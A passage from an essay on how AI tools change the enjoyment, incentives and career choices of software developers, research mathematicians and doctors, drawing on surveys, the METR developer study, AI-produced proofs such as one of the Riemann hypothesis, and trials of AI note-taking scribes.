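The last row is surprising, and may mean that people count code an agent wrote at their request as their own. The other rows describe conditions that many programmers enjoy. Mali and colleagues cite a survey in which 73 percent of open-source developers always or often lost track of time while programming. Programmers are unlikely to lose track of time when they have to wait for one agent, check another and then return to the first.

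Programmers with at least five years' experience reported a bigger change than those with less. Their ratings, averaged over all the statements with the unpleasant ones reversed, fell by 0.64 points, compared with 0.10 for the others. This fits the earlier evidence that AI makes work less enjoyable for the people who are best at it. But the less experienced group had only 14 members, and most of them had programmed without AI for two years or less, so they had little basis for comparison. The statements also don't measure enjoyment, and programmers who search the documentation less may not miss it.

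Mali and colleagues also asked nine people who had never programmed with AI what they expected. The nine predicted a fall more than twice as large as the one users reported, and thought they would write much less original code. They may have been wrong about the work, or they may have avoided AI because they would lose more than other people. If they were wrong, some students may be avoiding a job they would like.

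Developers' own accounts can miss changes in how they work. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of activity logs from 800 developers. Those who used AI wrote and deleted much more code and switched contexts more often. In a separate survey, 62 professional developers reported little change apart from higher productivity.

Mali and colleagues cite a study that surveyed the same engineers twice, six months apart. Both times, 84 percent felt more productive with AI. But the share who said it had worsened at least one of mental load, feedback and deep focus rose from 14 to 27 percent. The early pleasure may wear off, although average ratings of mental load and focus showed no clear change, and those of feedback improved.

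### Who misses writing code

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they said that 44 percent of the work they did with Claude was tasks they would not have enjoyed doing themselves. They would have enjoyed or not minded the rest, but not all of that was a loss, because 27 percent of the work with Claude would not have been done without it.

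These figures come from people who could often choose which tasks to hand over to AI. One said that the more a task excited them, the less likely they were to give it to Claude. If an employer wants agents to do everything, developers would have to hand over the exciting tasks too, and disliked tasks would presumably make up a smaller share of what they hand over.

The interviews show both the craft and result motives. One engineer had expected to feel scared or bored but was excited instead, saying "I actually just enjoy what I get out of writing code." Another said that "spending your day prompting Claude is not very fun or fulfilling". A third, who had programmed for 25 years, called the change the end of an era because feeling competent at programming was a core part of their professional satisfaction. A fourth missed the calm of reworking old code but would "gladly give that up" to get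 more done.

The engineer who turned out to care about results hadn't known this beforehand. Before coding agents, developers had to write the code to get the program, so they didn't need to find out which of the two they liked. Their predictions of how they would feel about losing the craft are therefore not very reliable, whether or not they expect to miss it.

Anthropic's staff are unusual because they work for a company that sells the tool. Their answers also weren't anonymous, and the interviewees were the first 53 people who replied. People who dislike coding with AI are less likely to work at Anthropic, and any who do may have kept quiet, although some staff did complain.

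First-person accounts on the web have the opposite bias, because contented developers rarely publish essays saying so. In *A grumpy screed about AI in software engineering*, Sutch (2026) writes that for 20 years the job was mostly "an actual daily pleasure". Even dull companies had interesting problems to solve. Now Sutch waits for a bot to produce the code, and the novelty has worn off.

In *Grief of a Craftsman*, the blogger suzyahyah (2026) also misses the learning. Before AI, suzyahyah would spend days with textbooks, working out the mathematics and the details of a program to write about them. Now AI gathers and digests the information, and suzyahyah writes that "it's not even fun anymore". Maya, in the earlier example, kept her curiosity value because the button explained how the program worked, but much of suzyahyah's pleasure lay in working it out.

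The same blogger has abandoned several half-written posts because AI could write them better, although nobody had replaced them with AI-written ones. This is close to what Gans's model predicts, that a machine can take the meaning out of work without doing the work.

Some developers' complaints about AI come from fear about future pay rather than lost enjoyment. In *LLMs are eroding my software engineering career* (the human in the loop, 2026), an engineer with ten years' experience had specialised in payment systems to stand out from other developers, and now sees that knowledge losing its value. Counting this complaint as evidence that developers miss their craft would exaggerate how many do.

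In *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*, Segal and Rachitsky (2026) see a similar division among technology workers in general. About half feel that AI has made them more capable and more excited about work than ever, while the other half are less sure of their value. Averaging the two groups would make it look as if AI had hardly changed anything.

### Paid work that developers refused

Economists often trust what people choose more than what they say, and call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI can do, found one by accident.

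In early 2025, METR ran an experiment in which experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects for $150 an hour. METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. In August 2025, METR began again with better tools, 57 developers and a lower rate of $50 an hour. This time, more of the people it approached refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI. Of the developers surveyed, 30 to 50 percent withheld tasks from the study that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

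The refusals suggest that developers don't generally long to write code by hand, since anyone who did would have welcomed $50 an hour to do it on their own project. At least some had come to find working by hand unpleasant. One participant said, "my head's going to explode", and compared the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

Most of the refusals may have had a simpler cause. Suppose three developers each have a task that, unless they submit it to the study, they will do with AI for no pay. Ravi doesn't mind whether he works by hand or with AI, but his task would take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. He values each hour saved at $70. If the draw allows AI, he gains $100 for work he would have done anyway. If it doesn't, he earns $1,000 but works 18 extra hours, which he values at $1,260. On average, submitting the task costs him $80, so he doesn't submit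 it. The table compares him with Lena, who is equally fast either way but hates working by hand, and Marta, who likes working by hand.

| | Hours with AI | Hours by hand | Value of an hour saved | Extra enjoyment per hour by hand | Average gain at $50 an hour | Average gain at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravi | 2 | 20 | $70 | 0 | −$80 | +$1,020 |
| Lena | 10 | 10 | $70 | −$120 | −$100 | +$900 |
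| Marta | 2 | 20 | $90 | +$10 | −$160 | +$940 |

All three would withhold the task at $50 an hour and submit it at $150. METR would see three identical choices, although only Lena dislikes working by hand, and Marta prefers it. METR also couldn't tell from these choices whether the developers changed their minds about working by hand between the two experiments, because the pay changed at the same time.

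METR thinks the main reason was the speed developers expected from AI, and that the pay cut probably contributed. Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for developers who had also been in the first experiment and 4 percent less for new ones, though both margins of error include zero. These gains seem too small to explain such strong reluctance, but the true gain was probably larger, because developers kept back the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. Expectations can also be wrong, as in the first experiment, where developers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

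An experiment could come closer to isolating enjoyment by asking developers the lowest pay they would accept for paid sessions of fixed length on set tasks, some with AI and some without. AI would not shorten the sessions, so a difference in the pay they asked for would mostly reflect how much they liked the work. The experiment could not remove the frustration of being slow, which is now part of how working by hand feels but may not have been before AI offered a faster way.

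So the refusals show only that some developers prefer working with AI to going back to working without it. The same developers could still have enjoyed their jobs more in 2021, when nobody they competed with had an agent either.

Developers who were unwilling to work without AI dropped out of METR's study, so its sample underrepresents them. The survey by Wu and colleagues has the opposite gap, because developers who won't work with agents could not take part.

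### Pressure to produce more

The way employers introduce AI may be making developers unhappy. A developer who has to submit twice as many changes as last year, like those at the company studied by He and colleagues, could come to hate the job even if they like the tool.

Sutch writes that refusing to use AI is no longer realistic. Developers who refuse will stand out for their attitude or for submitting fewer changes than colleagues, and companies now ask applicants what they think of AI. Hale (2026), in *AI is changing what it means to be a software developer*, reports that developers are using AI to keep managers happy. The News International's *AI is reshaping software engineering, here's what developers say* (2026) describes a craze in May 2026 for "tokenmaxxing", or running as much text as possible through AI. The main complaint in TechSpot's *Engineer says Claude Code has made his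 job "soul-sucking"* (2026) is about 12-hour days spent pressing enter, though the long hours may explain part of the dissatisfaction.

Counting developers' code changes or AI use could also make the work feel less like their own. Deci thought paying students for each puzzle had this effect. A target takes away developers' freedom to keep an exciting task for themselves, because doing it by hand would lower their count. The loss of the craft is then hard to separate from the pressure to produce, because the pressure makes people give up the craft.

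Wu and colleagues find some sign of this pressure. Developers who found it more demanding to watch agents while doing other work were more likely to say that agents had reduced their satisfaction, and that other people's productivity made them doubt their own way of working. The correlations are moderate (0.34 and 0.37) and can't show which came first. Mali and colleagues find that people rushed to meet deadlines about equally with and without AI. But a company's target applies to all of a developer's work, so it could make them rush more in both cases without creating a difference between the ratings.

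If targets are the main cause of unhappiness, people who care only about results should be unhappy too, and developers should still enjoy using agents on their own projects. suzyahyah's account suggests otherwise, because no manager had set a target for the blog posts. *Engineers grieve a job that no longer exists* (Bilić Arar, 2026) also attributes burnout to engineers' change in identity from builder to reviewer, not to the amount of work. Comparing developers who use the same tools at companies with and without targets would be a better test. The answer matters to employers because they can drop a target quickly but can't easily restore the craft if their competitors have given it up.

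### Whether developers are leaving

Kasra Kyanzadeh joined the OpenAI team that makes the coding agent Codex in June 2026 and left software two months later to make films. According to The News International's *OpenAI engineer quite coding for filmmaking* (2026), he said coding agents had left him lonelier. He had spent his career looking for rooms full of clever people, and he seems to have lost the company of colleagues. Some of Anthropic's engineers also said they talked to colleagues less because they now asked Claude first, though about half noticed no change.

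One departure shows that this can happen, but not how often. Kyanzadeh was the fourth person hired at one start-up and the first at another, so he may have been able to afford a change that most developers can't.

There is little evidence about larger numbers of developers, and little of it concerns enjoyment. The natural experiment with Copilot, described in the previous section, detected no rise in the number of people leaving, but it ended in June 2025, before most developers used agents. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 46 percent were not looking for a new job, although three quarters of those in work were "complacent" or unhappy. *C'est une période incertaine pour les développeurs*, a French summary of Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* (2026), says that many developers fear they will have to change career, which suggests that they would rather stay.

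In Stack Overflow's 2026 results, the share of developers who work in an organisation of one person rose from about 4 to 10 percent. But according to Stack Overflow's own summary, the share who call themselves freelance, contract or self-employed workers stayed about the same. The results page still says that more developers are "finding freedom" in self-employment, and links this trend to falling satisfaction. Even if more people now work for themselves, they are still developers, and some may have become self-employed because they could not find a job.

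A low rate of leaving would not show that developers are content. If Sutch is right that nearly every employer now expects people to use AI, many who miss the craft will stay, like Priya, because they have no better alternative, and only surveys will show their unhappiness.

A change in enjoyment might show up sooner in open-source projects, because many contributors are unpaid and can stop. It could be tracked by counting how many volunteers still contribute, and how many of those who stopped had written their code by hand. Those counts would be more useful than the number of code changes on GitHub, since one person with an agent can submit more changes than several people did before. METR estimates that Claude Code alone writes about 4 percent of the code changes on GitHub.

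## Mathematics: few posts, strong motives and machines that prove theorems

Developers who no longer enjoy their work can still earn well from it, because companies need software. Research mathematicians are in a weaker position. They compete for few posts, and many could earn more elsewhere. Much of what they enjoy is proving theorems, which AI can now do even for the most famous problems.

### Chosen for theorems, paid to teach

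After a doctorate, a young mathematician usually spends several years as a postdoc, a researcher on a temporary contract. The next step is a tenure-track post, which can become permanent. Applicants for these posts compete mainly on their papers in leading journals, as DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) explains.

There are too few permanent academic posts for everyone who earns a doctorate in mathematics. If a professor trains eight doctoral students over a career and the number of posts stays the same, only one of the eight can take the professor's place. The American Mathematical Society (AMS) counted 1,960 new doctorates in the mathematical sciences in 2017–18 at the 293 of 324 doctorate-granting departments that answered its survey. Even if all 324 departments had each hired two people for permanent posts that year, about two thirds of these graduates would have had to look elsewhere.

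In 2024, new American doctorate holders in every broad field expected higher median salaries in industry than in universities. In most fields, the expected median was also higher for university jobs than for postdocs, but not in mathematics and statistics. People who stay in academic mathematics therefore give up pay for years, and like Stern's biologists, they presumably get something else in return.

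Universities employ mathematicians largely because students need teaching. According to *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026), the jobs exist because some students major in mathematics and many more take mathematics courses as part of a degree in engineering, business or computer science. Public research grants also support mathematicians, but this funding is under strain. Avigad, who directs a new institute funded by the US National Science Foundation, says the foundation launched it while facing "serious budgetary constraints".

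But universities choose mathematicians mainly for their theorems. Under the profession's unwritten rules, Bessis writes in *The fall of the theorem economy*, the best jobs go to the people who prove the hardest theorems, new definitions earn no credit, and explaining other people's work can even count against you. Bessis became known for solving an old conjecture, but considers the definition that made the solution possible a better achievement. The system worked because solving a famous problem was good evidence that someone had found a new idea, and the solution was much easier to judge than the idea itself.

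### When Soviet mathematicians arrived

American mathematicians have faced sudden competition before. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and about 30 percent of them settled in the United States, according to NBER's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), which summarises a study by the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran. Soviet mathematicians had worked largely apart from Americans for decades and specialised in different fields, so the newcomers competed with some Americans much more than with others.

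Borjas and Doran used data on mathematicians' publications, citations and employers, and looked at how much each American's research overlapped with Soviet research. One simple way to measure overlap is to compare the American's and the Soviets' shares of papers in each subfield, take the smaller share, and add these up. Suppose 50 percent of Soviet papers are on differential equations, 30 percent on probability and 20 percent on algebra. An American with 60 percent of papers on differential equations, 30 percent on probability and 10 percent on algebra has an overlap of 50 + 30 + 10 = 90 percent. One with no papers on differential equations, 20 percent on probability and 80 percent on algebra has an overlap of 0 + 20 + 20 = 40 percent.

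University budgets and other conditions in the 1990s should have affected both Americans. If the first's output falls relative to the second's after 1992, the most likely cause is the Soviet arrivals, unless interest in differential equations was already fading.

The Americans whose research overlapped most with Soviet work became less productive, although they might have learned from the newcomers. They were more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing, and less likely to write a very successful paper. The total output of the Americans already in the field shrank, but the Soviets' own work filled the gap, so readers of mathematics lost little. Some of those who stopped publishing probably kept their jobs, since a tenured professor can go on teaching without writing papers.

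Unlike the Soviet mathematicians, AI solves problems without taking a post. The table shows an invented subfield in which 60 applicants compete for posts each year. Ten immigrants take 5 posts and solve 10 problems, while a machine solves 30.

| Situation | Posts left for the 60 applicants | Good problems left | Applicants per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 40 | 3 |
| Immigrants arrive | 15 | 30 | 4 |
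| Machine arrives | 20 | 10 | 3 |
| Machine arrives and the university cuts 5 posts | 15 | 10 | 4 |

A machine that proves theorems does not change applicants' average chance of getting a post, but it makes the post less appealing to anyone who wanted it in order to solve problems. It also changes who gets hired, because few applicants can now point to a theorem of their own. Pay and the number of posts fall only if someone decides that fewer mathematicians are needed.

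An American mathematician in 1992 could also switch to a subfield with few Soviets in it. AI can work in every subfield, so switching offers less protection. But anyone can use AI to help finish a proof, whereas a Soviet rival had no duty to help an American.

### What AI proved between May and November 2026

*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) and *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede) together list all but one of the results in the table. *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) covers the remaining result.

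| Date in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| May | An AI model disproves a conjecture by Paul Erdős, open for 80 years, about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane |
| August | OpenAI publishes ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science |
| September | OpenAI publishes a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow |
| 6 October | OpenAI publishes solutions to more than 700 other open problems |
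| October | AI proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis |
| 20 November | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis |

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. Near a large number *x*, about one number in every ln *x* is prime. Adding up these densities gives an estimate of π(*x*), the number of primes up to *x*:

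Li(*x*) = ∫₂ˣ d*t* / ln *t*.

Up to a million, the estimate is about 78,627 primes and the true number is 78,498, so the error is about 129. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that the error up to *x* never exceeds a constant times √*x* ln *x*. The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis requires only that the error grows no faster than *x* raised to some power smaller than 1.

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the organisations responsible for Lean confirmed the proof by the next day. A month earlier, according to DeepTech, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would settle the hypothesis together around 2050.

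Nobody has read the whole proof. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted that this was a joke and that it was 60,000. McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard in *After the heroes*: "We don't even know why the theorem is true."

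Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, put a 940-page manuscript online. Its author, Alessandro Masullo, had worked on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for 12 years without AI. APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026) reports that the plan had been to spend another year polishing the manuscript and asking experts to check it.

Much of the debate about AI and mathematics is older than these results. Avigad wrote in March 2026, when the best AI system had solved six out of ten research-level test problems. Bessis, writing that spring, imagined an AI company producing a 2-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis a year later, but added, "I don't expect this exact scenario to unfold". Baker wrote *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* in September, just after the Navier–Stokes announcement,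 and still had dozens of problems that publicly available models couldn't solve. Arguments that rest on what AI can't yet prove have aged badly, while those about why people do mathematics, or who pays for it, have held up better.

### What young mathematicians plan to do

Brandenberger and colleagues, three doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed 268 doctoral students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October 2026. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, gives these results:

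| Question | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Getting a tenure-track post | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Using AI for research, among those who do | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

The 70 percent figure doesn't show how many people will leave. The survey spread through email lists, word of mouth and conference chats, so people with strong feelings were probably more likely to answer. It also recorded only whether their chance of staying had risen or fallen, not by how much. If 70 people in 100 lower their chance from 60 to 55 percent, the field can expect to lose three or four more people, but if they lower it to 20 percent, it can expect to lose 28 more. Almost all the answers came in before OpenAI's release of 6 October, and all came in before the proof of the Riemann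 hypothesis, so the mood may be worse now.

Respondents who explained their answers gave reasons related to both pay and enjoyment. Some worried that universities and funders would use AI as an excuse to hire fewer people. Another disliked the "maximum AI" version of mathematics and might leave because of it, but recognised that avoiding AI also makes it harder to get hired. In Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026), an anonymous doctoral student who has decided to leave says job security is not the reason. The student could accept that AI does better mathematics, but feels the profession is turning into "something I did not sign up for".

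AI also makes ambitious projects riskier. Suppose that each month there is a 5 percent chance that someone using AI will publish the answer first. A three-month project then has an 86 percent chance of finishing first, a one-year project 54 percent and a five-year project only 5 percent. The longest projects are therefore the first to become too risky, although they may teach a mathematician the most. One respondent had already lost the incentive to work on at least two projects.

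People can protect themselves by keeping their problems secret. Several respondents now share less about unfinished work, which they used to enjoy discussing. One described a visitor who heard about a research group's problem and sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof, although the group had chosen to work on it with little AI. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* recounts that sixteenth-century Italian mathematicians, who won jobs in equation-solving duels, also hid their formulas from rivals.

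Proving a theorem has also become weaker evidence of ability. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants for a post are exceptional. Before AI, 16 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80 have proved an impressive theorem, so a committee that picks at random from these 24 has a two in three chance of picking an exceptional applicant. With AI, the numbers rise to 18 and 48, and the chance falls to 27 percent.

Baker sees a consensus forming among journal editors that they should judge a paper's mathematics regardless of how much of it AI did, which leaves hiring committees to work out what the author contributed. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want committees to rely more on talks, discussions, oral examinations and mentoring. These methods should reveal who understands a subject, though they take more time than counting papers and may favour confident speakers. Established professors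 don't need these tests because they proved their ability before AI could do the mathematics for them.

AI helps many of the same people with their work. Respondents used it to understand papers, search the literature and get past obstacles, and one said it had greatly increased the speed and strength of their results. But some bought it mainly to keep up. Among respondents with a subscription, 62 percent paid for it themselves. According to DeepTech, about 17 percent of all respondents paid $200 a month for the most expensive version of ChatGPT. If everyone buys the same tool and the number of posts stays fixed, the spending doesn't improve any applicant's chances of getting a job.

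### Reasons to keep doing mathematics

Many mathematicians think the goal of their work is understanding, and that proving theorems is a means to it. Bill Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, wrote that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Bessis agrees and sees theorem proving as a stand-in for an aim that is harder to measure. On this view, mathematicians still have plenty to do after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody yet understands it. Madore (2026), in *Letter to a worried student*, similarly told a student considering a career change that computers can't do our understanding for us.

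The survey seems to support Thurston. When asked what they liked about mathematics, respondents most often chose understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty, ahead of solving problems. Yet more than half would not want a career whose main creative task was "proof digestion", or getting the mathematical community to understand a proof that a computer has already checked.

These answers are compatible if people value understanding that they have reached themselves. One respondent compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. You can cross it safely, but you don't know why it had to stand there because you have never touched the walls of the valley. Digestion also involves a lot of explaining to others, which earns little recognition under the rules Bessis describes, and some respondents didn't believe that anyone would fund it. At least one respondent, though,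 had always cared more about finding things out than about being the person who did it: "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine."

De Toffoli and Duede argue that the AI's output isn't really a proof because a proof must give people insight, but this is a dispute about the word "proof". The computer check establishes that the Riemann hypothesis is true, though mathematicians still lack an explanation. They may have one soon, since human experts have already unpacked the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge thinks most of the 60,000 pages are probably unnecessary. Tao, in a lecture that McBurnett quotes, wants more credit for giving a theorem "its right proof rather than its first proof". If AI learns to find the right proof too, people who want to understand will have more to read, but less reason to make a career of writing explanations.

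AI can also remove the reward for a piece of work while leaving much of the work undone. In 2024 a group of mostly young researchers began to write a Lean version of Maryna Viazovska's proof about the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. Nobody doubted the proof, but the group wanted to understand it better and build a library that others could use. The company Math Inc. first helped them, then went silent and finished the Lean version with its own AI.

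Bessis calls the result an orphaned block of 200,000 lines and thinks nobody has a reason to tidy it up, because the company has taken the credit for being first. Avigad, who followed events closely, is more hopeful because the company agreed to credit the group and help bring the code up to its standards. Both accounts suggest that it matters whether people or a machine finish the proof first. People will explain and tidy a result they are proud of, but tidying a machine's proof is a chore unless the profession rewards it.

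Avigad's own answer is that mathematicians should adapt by taking charge of AI and using it to do the mathematics they love. Avigad also asks whether it would be so bad if AI helped settle the great problems that remain. That help would not be bad for people who care strongly about the result, but it offers less to someone who wanted to settle one of those problems without it.

Some of the pleasure of mathematics comes from other people. Baker quotes a colleague, Josephine Yu, who feels in conversation with earlier mathematicians when doing research and says AI-generated mathematics doesn't bring "the same level of awe or joy". *Math after AI* describes the community of scientists as the one constant since Archimedes, while patrons, universities and methods have come and gone. AI may weaken personal contact within that community. Some respondents had asked a professor for guidance and been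 told to ask AI, and one had repeatedly been sent AI-generated proofs to check and felt demoted from collaborator to checker of machine output. Another expected the social side of mathematics to grow once problem solving mattered less.

Enjoyment is still a good reason to do mathematics, just as people still play chess for fun even though computers play better. Anyone can do mathematics at home in the evening, but an academic post gives people time to do it all day, and someone else has to pay for that time.

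### Reasons for anyone to pay for it

Mathematicians' enjoyment of their work gives universities a reason to pay them less. Paying for understanding is easier to justify, but the sums so far are small. In October 2026 the Simons Foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic announced a $15 million programme that will fund workshops, help check AI-assisted results and give researchers access to AI models. One critic cited by DeepTech estimates that the money would cover only a few dozen two-year postdocs.

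Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, considers an argument against paying people to do mathematics, which is that a society that wants mathematical truth above all should fund whoever or whatever produces the most of it. Aougab replies that mathematics is by definition a human practice. This will persuade people who already value the practice, but a government that wants better engineering or secure communications can accept the definition and still spend the money on computers.

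*Math after AI* makes a more practical argument. Nobody can predict which mathematics will prove useful. In 1940 G. H. Hardy saw no military use for number theory or relativity, but both later had one. Since such uses take decades to appear, a society that replaced its mathematicians with AI could not know for a long time whether it had lost anything. That is a reason to keep some human mathematicians as insurance, but it doesn't show how many are needed. The unpredictability is also a reason to explore many directions, which AI might do more cheaply.

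Teaching is the most secure source of money, and AI that proves theorems does not directly replace it. Suppose a department has 50 posts and courses for engineering students pay for 30 of them. If AI proved every open conjecture, the department could still keep those 30. But if the engineering school decided that its students needed half as much mathematics, the department would lose 15 of them. Avigad fears something like this, because students can already use AI to do the homework that mathematicians have set for decades.

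Baker expects universities to value good teaching more, and argues that people who devote their lives to mathematics will continue to teach it best. Even if that is right, universities can hire lecturers who teach full time and do no research, so demand for teaching may protect jobs in mathematics but not the research time that attracted many people to them.

One respondent imagined an administrator choosing between $2,000 worth of AI use for a professor and $40,000 a year for a postdoc. A university that wants only theorems would choose the AI. But if the postdoc also teaches courses that would otherwise cost the university $30,000, the research costs $10,000, which is $8,000 more than the AI. For that difference, the university gets someone who understands the results, helps students and may become a professor. The postdoc's job depends on whether the people who control the budget think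 that is worth the money.

The case for protecting training is about the longer term. Baker wants to help doctoral students through the present confusion, and Yu says they need time and space to struggle. If universities stopped training mathematicians for ten years, they could not quickly start again, because the next generation would have few people to learn from. Society will also need some people who can tell whether a formal statement means what its users think it means. Someone had to be able to tell, for example, that Alpöge's code really stated the Riemann hypothesis. These are good reasons to pay for some mathematicians, but probably not to train about 2,000 mathematics PhDs a year in one country.

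### Who leaves and who applies

AI companies presumably pay mathematicians more than universities do, and they have models and computing power that outsiders lack. The Navier–Stokes solution, for instance, took what Baker describes as millions of dollars' worth of computing on OpenAI's internal models. A mathematician who most wants to see great problems solved can therefore gain both pay and nonmonetary value by moving to an AI company, while one who loves working with pencil and paper gains only the pay.

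Bessis, who left academia to found a machine-learning company, writes that many young mathematicians are joining AI companies, but doesn't say how many. Even a small number could matter if they are among the strongest candidates. If AI companies hired 100 of 2,000 new mathematics PhDs a year, universities would lose 5 percent of the total, but half of the best 200 if all 100 came from that group. Bessis says the companies are recruiting the few people who are good at both mathematics and working with AI agents, but expects this to slow as more people have both skills and the companies fill their positions.

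Universities could still fill their posts, because they have more applicants than they need. The average quality would fall if the people with the best alternatives left first, as in the finance example. But if those who leave mainly wanted to solve problems, the rest may be better suited to teaching and explaining, which universities may increasingly want.

Enrolment doesn't yet reflect how new students have reacted to the results in the table above. Most people who began a doctorate in autumn 2026 had applied the previous winter, before any of those results. The first applicants who know about all of them are deciding now. One survey respondent thought some people would probably still want to be mathematicians even if AI solved every concrete problem, but expected them to be "a different crowd". Another could no longer think of a way to persuade a school student to take a mathematics degree,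 except to say that no other degree seemed any safer from AI.

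## Medicine: high pay, paperwork and the case of radiology

Licensing gives doctors a protection from AI that programmers and mathematicians lack, and it accounts for part of doctors' high pay. But doctors spend hours a day on paperwork, which few of them chose medicine for. AI that writes their notes should make the job more enjoyable, but AI that makes diagnoses could take away a task many of them like. Radiologists have faced the possibility of losing that task for ten years.

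### What drives doctors out

Most American doctors like their jobs. In 2025 the American Medical Association (AMA) collected nearly 19,000 responses from doctors at 106 health systems and other organisations. *Physician burnout rate continues to decline, falling to nearly 42%* (Berg, 2026) reports that 77 percent were satisfied with their jobs and 41.9 percent had at least one symptom of burnout, so at least 19 percent were satisfied despite having a symptom. The main sources of stress were poor electronic record systems, unsupportive or secretive leaders, staff shortages and too many administrative tasks, rather than patients.

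Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, measured how long clinicians (doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants) spend on records at five American academic health systems. Before they got an AI note-taker, clinicians who later adopted one spent 7.4 hours in the record system for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, including 2.7 hours writing notes. Of those 7.4 hours, 3.5 fell outside scheduled hours.

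In a study of 712,000 doctors who treated Medicare patients, the share leaving practice each year rose from 3.5 percent in 2013 to 4.9 percent in 2019 (UCSF, *New Research Reveals Rising Physician Attrition Puts Healthcare Workforce at Risk*). If every doctor had the same chance of leaving each year, those rates would mean average careers of 29 and 20 years. Women were 44 percent more likely to leave than men, and Medical Economics (2026) reports that they also leave younger.

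The share of doctors who left traditional Medicare in a year doubled from 1.8 percent in 2010 to 3.6 percent in 2023, according to a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Chernew (summarised in HealthDay, 2025). Retirement explains some of these exits, but the rate rose fastest among primary care doctors even after adjusting for age. Neprash and Chernew suggest that patients' online messages and documentation demands may be part of the reason.

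Primary care seems to fit this explanation. In Rotenstein and colleagues' sample, primary care clinicians spent 8.7 hours in the record system for every eight hours of appointments, while clinicians in surgical specialties spent 5.9. In 2023, 4.4 percent of primary care doctors left Medicare, compared with 3.0 percent of surgical specialists. But clinicians in medical specialties spent more time on records than those in surgical specialties, at 6.9 hours, and doctors in medical specialties left least often, at 2.5 percent. Pay may also matter, because primary care doctors earn less than most specialists.

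Burnout doesn't predict exits very well either. Mega Doctor News' *Physician Burnout Eases Overall, but Specialty Disparities Persist* reports burnout among 31.6 percent of psychiatrists, one of the lowest rates of any specialty, but 10.1 percent of psychiatrists left practice in 2019, about twice the average. The two figures are from different years, and a psychiatrist who stops taking Medicare patients but keeps a private practice may appear in the Medicare data to have left, so the number of doctors who give up medicine could be lower than the data suggest.

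Counts of exits also leave out doctors who cut their hours. If one doctor in ten cuts their hours by a fifth, patients lose 2 percent of doctors' time, the same as if one in fifty had left. In the AMA survey, 78.1 percent of part-time doctors were satisfied, compared with 75.9 percent of full-time ones. The small gap could mean that shorter hours do little to improve satisfaction, or that the least satisfied doctors tend to cut their hours.

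Paperwork is only one of the reasons doctors leave, and AI that writes notes can't fix unsupportive management. The Becker's ASC Review article *What’s pushing physicians out of practice 9 years early?* describes a survey in which 45 percent of doctors who had left gave leadership or administration as their main reason.

### Trials of AI note-taking

An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note, which the doctor corrects. The best evidence on how scribes affect doctors comes from three randomised trials.

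Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to Nabla, DAX Copilot or no AI scribe for two months. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, describe a trial with 66 clinicians in Wisconsin. All of them got a scribe, but they were randomly assigned to one of three start dates, so those still waiting served as the comparison. Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing ambient scribes*, had 160 clinicians at Duke University try two products, half in each order.

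| Trial | Time spent writing notes | Exhaustion or burnout |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA, Nabla | 9.5% less, or about 23 seconds a note | 0.23 lower on a scale of 0 to 4 (could just be chance) |
| UCLA, DAX Copilot | no clear change | 0.32 lower on the same scale |
| Wisconsin | about 20 minutes a day less | 0.44 lower on a scale of 1 to 5 |
| Duke | 3 minutes a day less with one product than with the other | lower with both products |

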